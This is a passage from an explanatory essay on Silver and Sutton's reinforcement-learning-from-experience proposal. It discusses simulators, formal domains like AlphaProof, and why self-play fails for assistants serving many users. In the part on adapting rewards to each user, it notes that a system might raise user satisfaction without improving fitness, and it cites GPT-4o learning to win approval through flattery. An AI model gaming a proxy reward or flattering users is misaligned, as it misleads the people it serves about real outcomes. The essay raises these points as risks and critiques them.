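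Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think that no simulator will remove this difficulty. According to Sequoia Capital, their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so a system has to keep updating its approximations. The staff member in the chess discussion took a different view, arguing that developers already make heavy use of simulated environments for reinforcement learning and that nobody knows how realistic these must be for a system to reach a given level of ability.

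Programming and formal mathematics avoid much of the problem because a computer can run code or check a proof at once, without a model of hospitals or customers. AlphaProof's 100 million generated proofs are therefore much more like AlphaZero's games than like a health assistant's experience. They show that Silver and Sutton's approach can work when feedback is fast and exact, but they are weak evidence that it would work for advice whose effects take months to appear.

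### One opponent and many people

In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. A program can therefore train well against a copy of itself, because the copy plays for the opposite result and improves at the same rate. A language model has many users, who may want different things from the same answer.

Suppose 70% of users prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones. A reward model that fits their choices scores short answers 0.85 points higher, since log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If the language model cannot tell the users apart, training without a KL penalty will lead it to always give short answers, even to the 30% who prefer long ones, although no rater made a mistake.

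Silver and Sutton propose adapting the reward to each user. If a user asked to "improve my fitness", a network would combine measurements such as heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination if the user was dissatisfied. They argue that people could often correct a badly chosen reward this way before it did serious harm, but they do not claim that this guarantees good behaviour. The final measure would be the user's satisfaction, which a system might raise without improving the user's fitness. A commenter on *Chess bots do not have goals* cites GPT-4o, which learned to win users' approval through flattery.

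Self-play would not easily solve this problem. If one copy of a language model played the user and another the assistant, both would make the same mistakes about what people want, much as both copies of KataGo misjudged the same rings of stones. Developers would need real users to reveal those mistakes.
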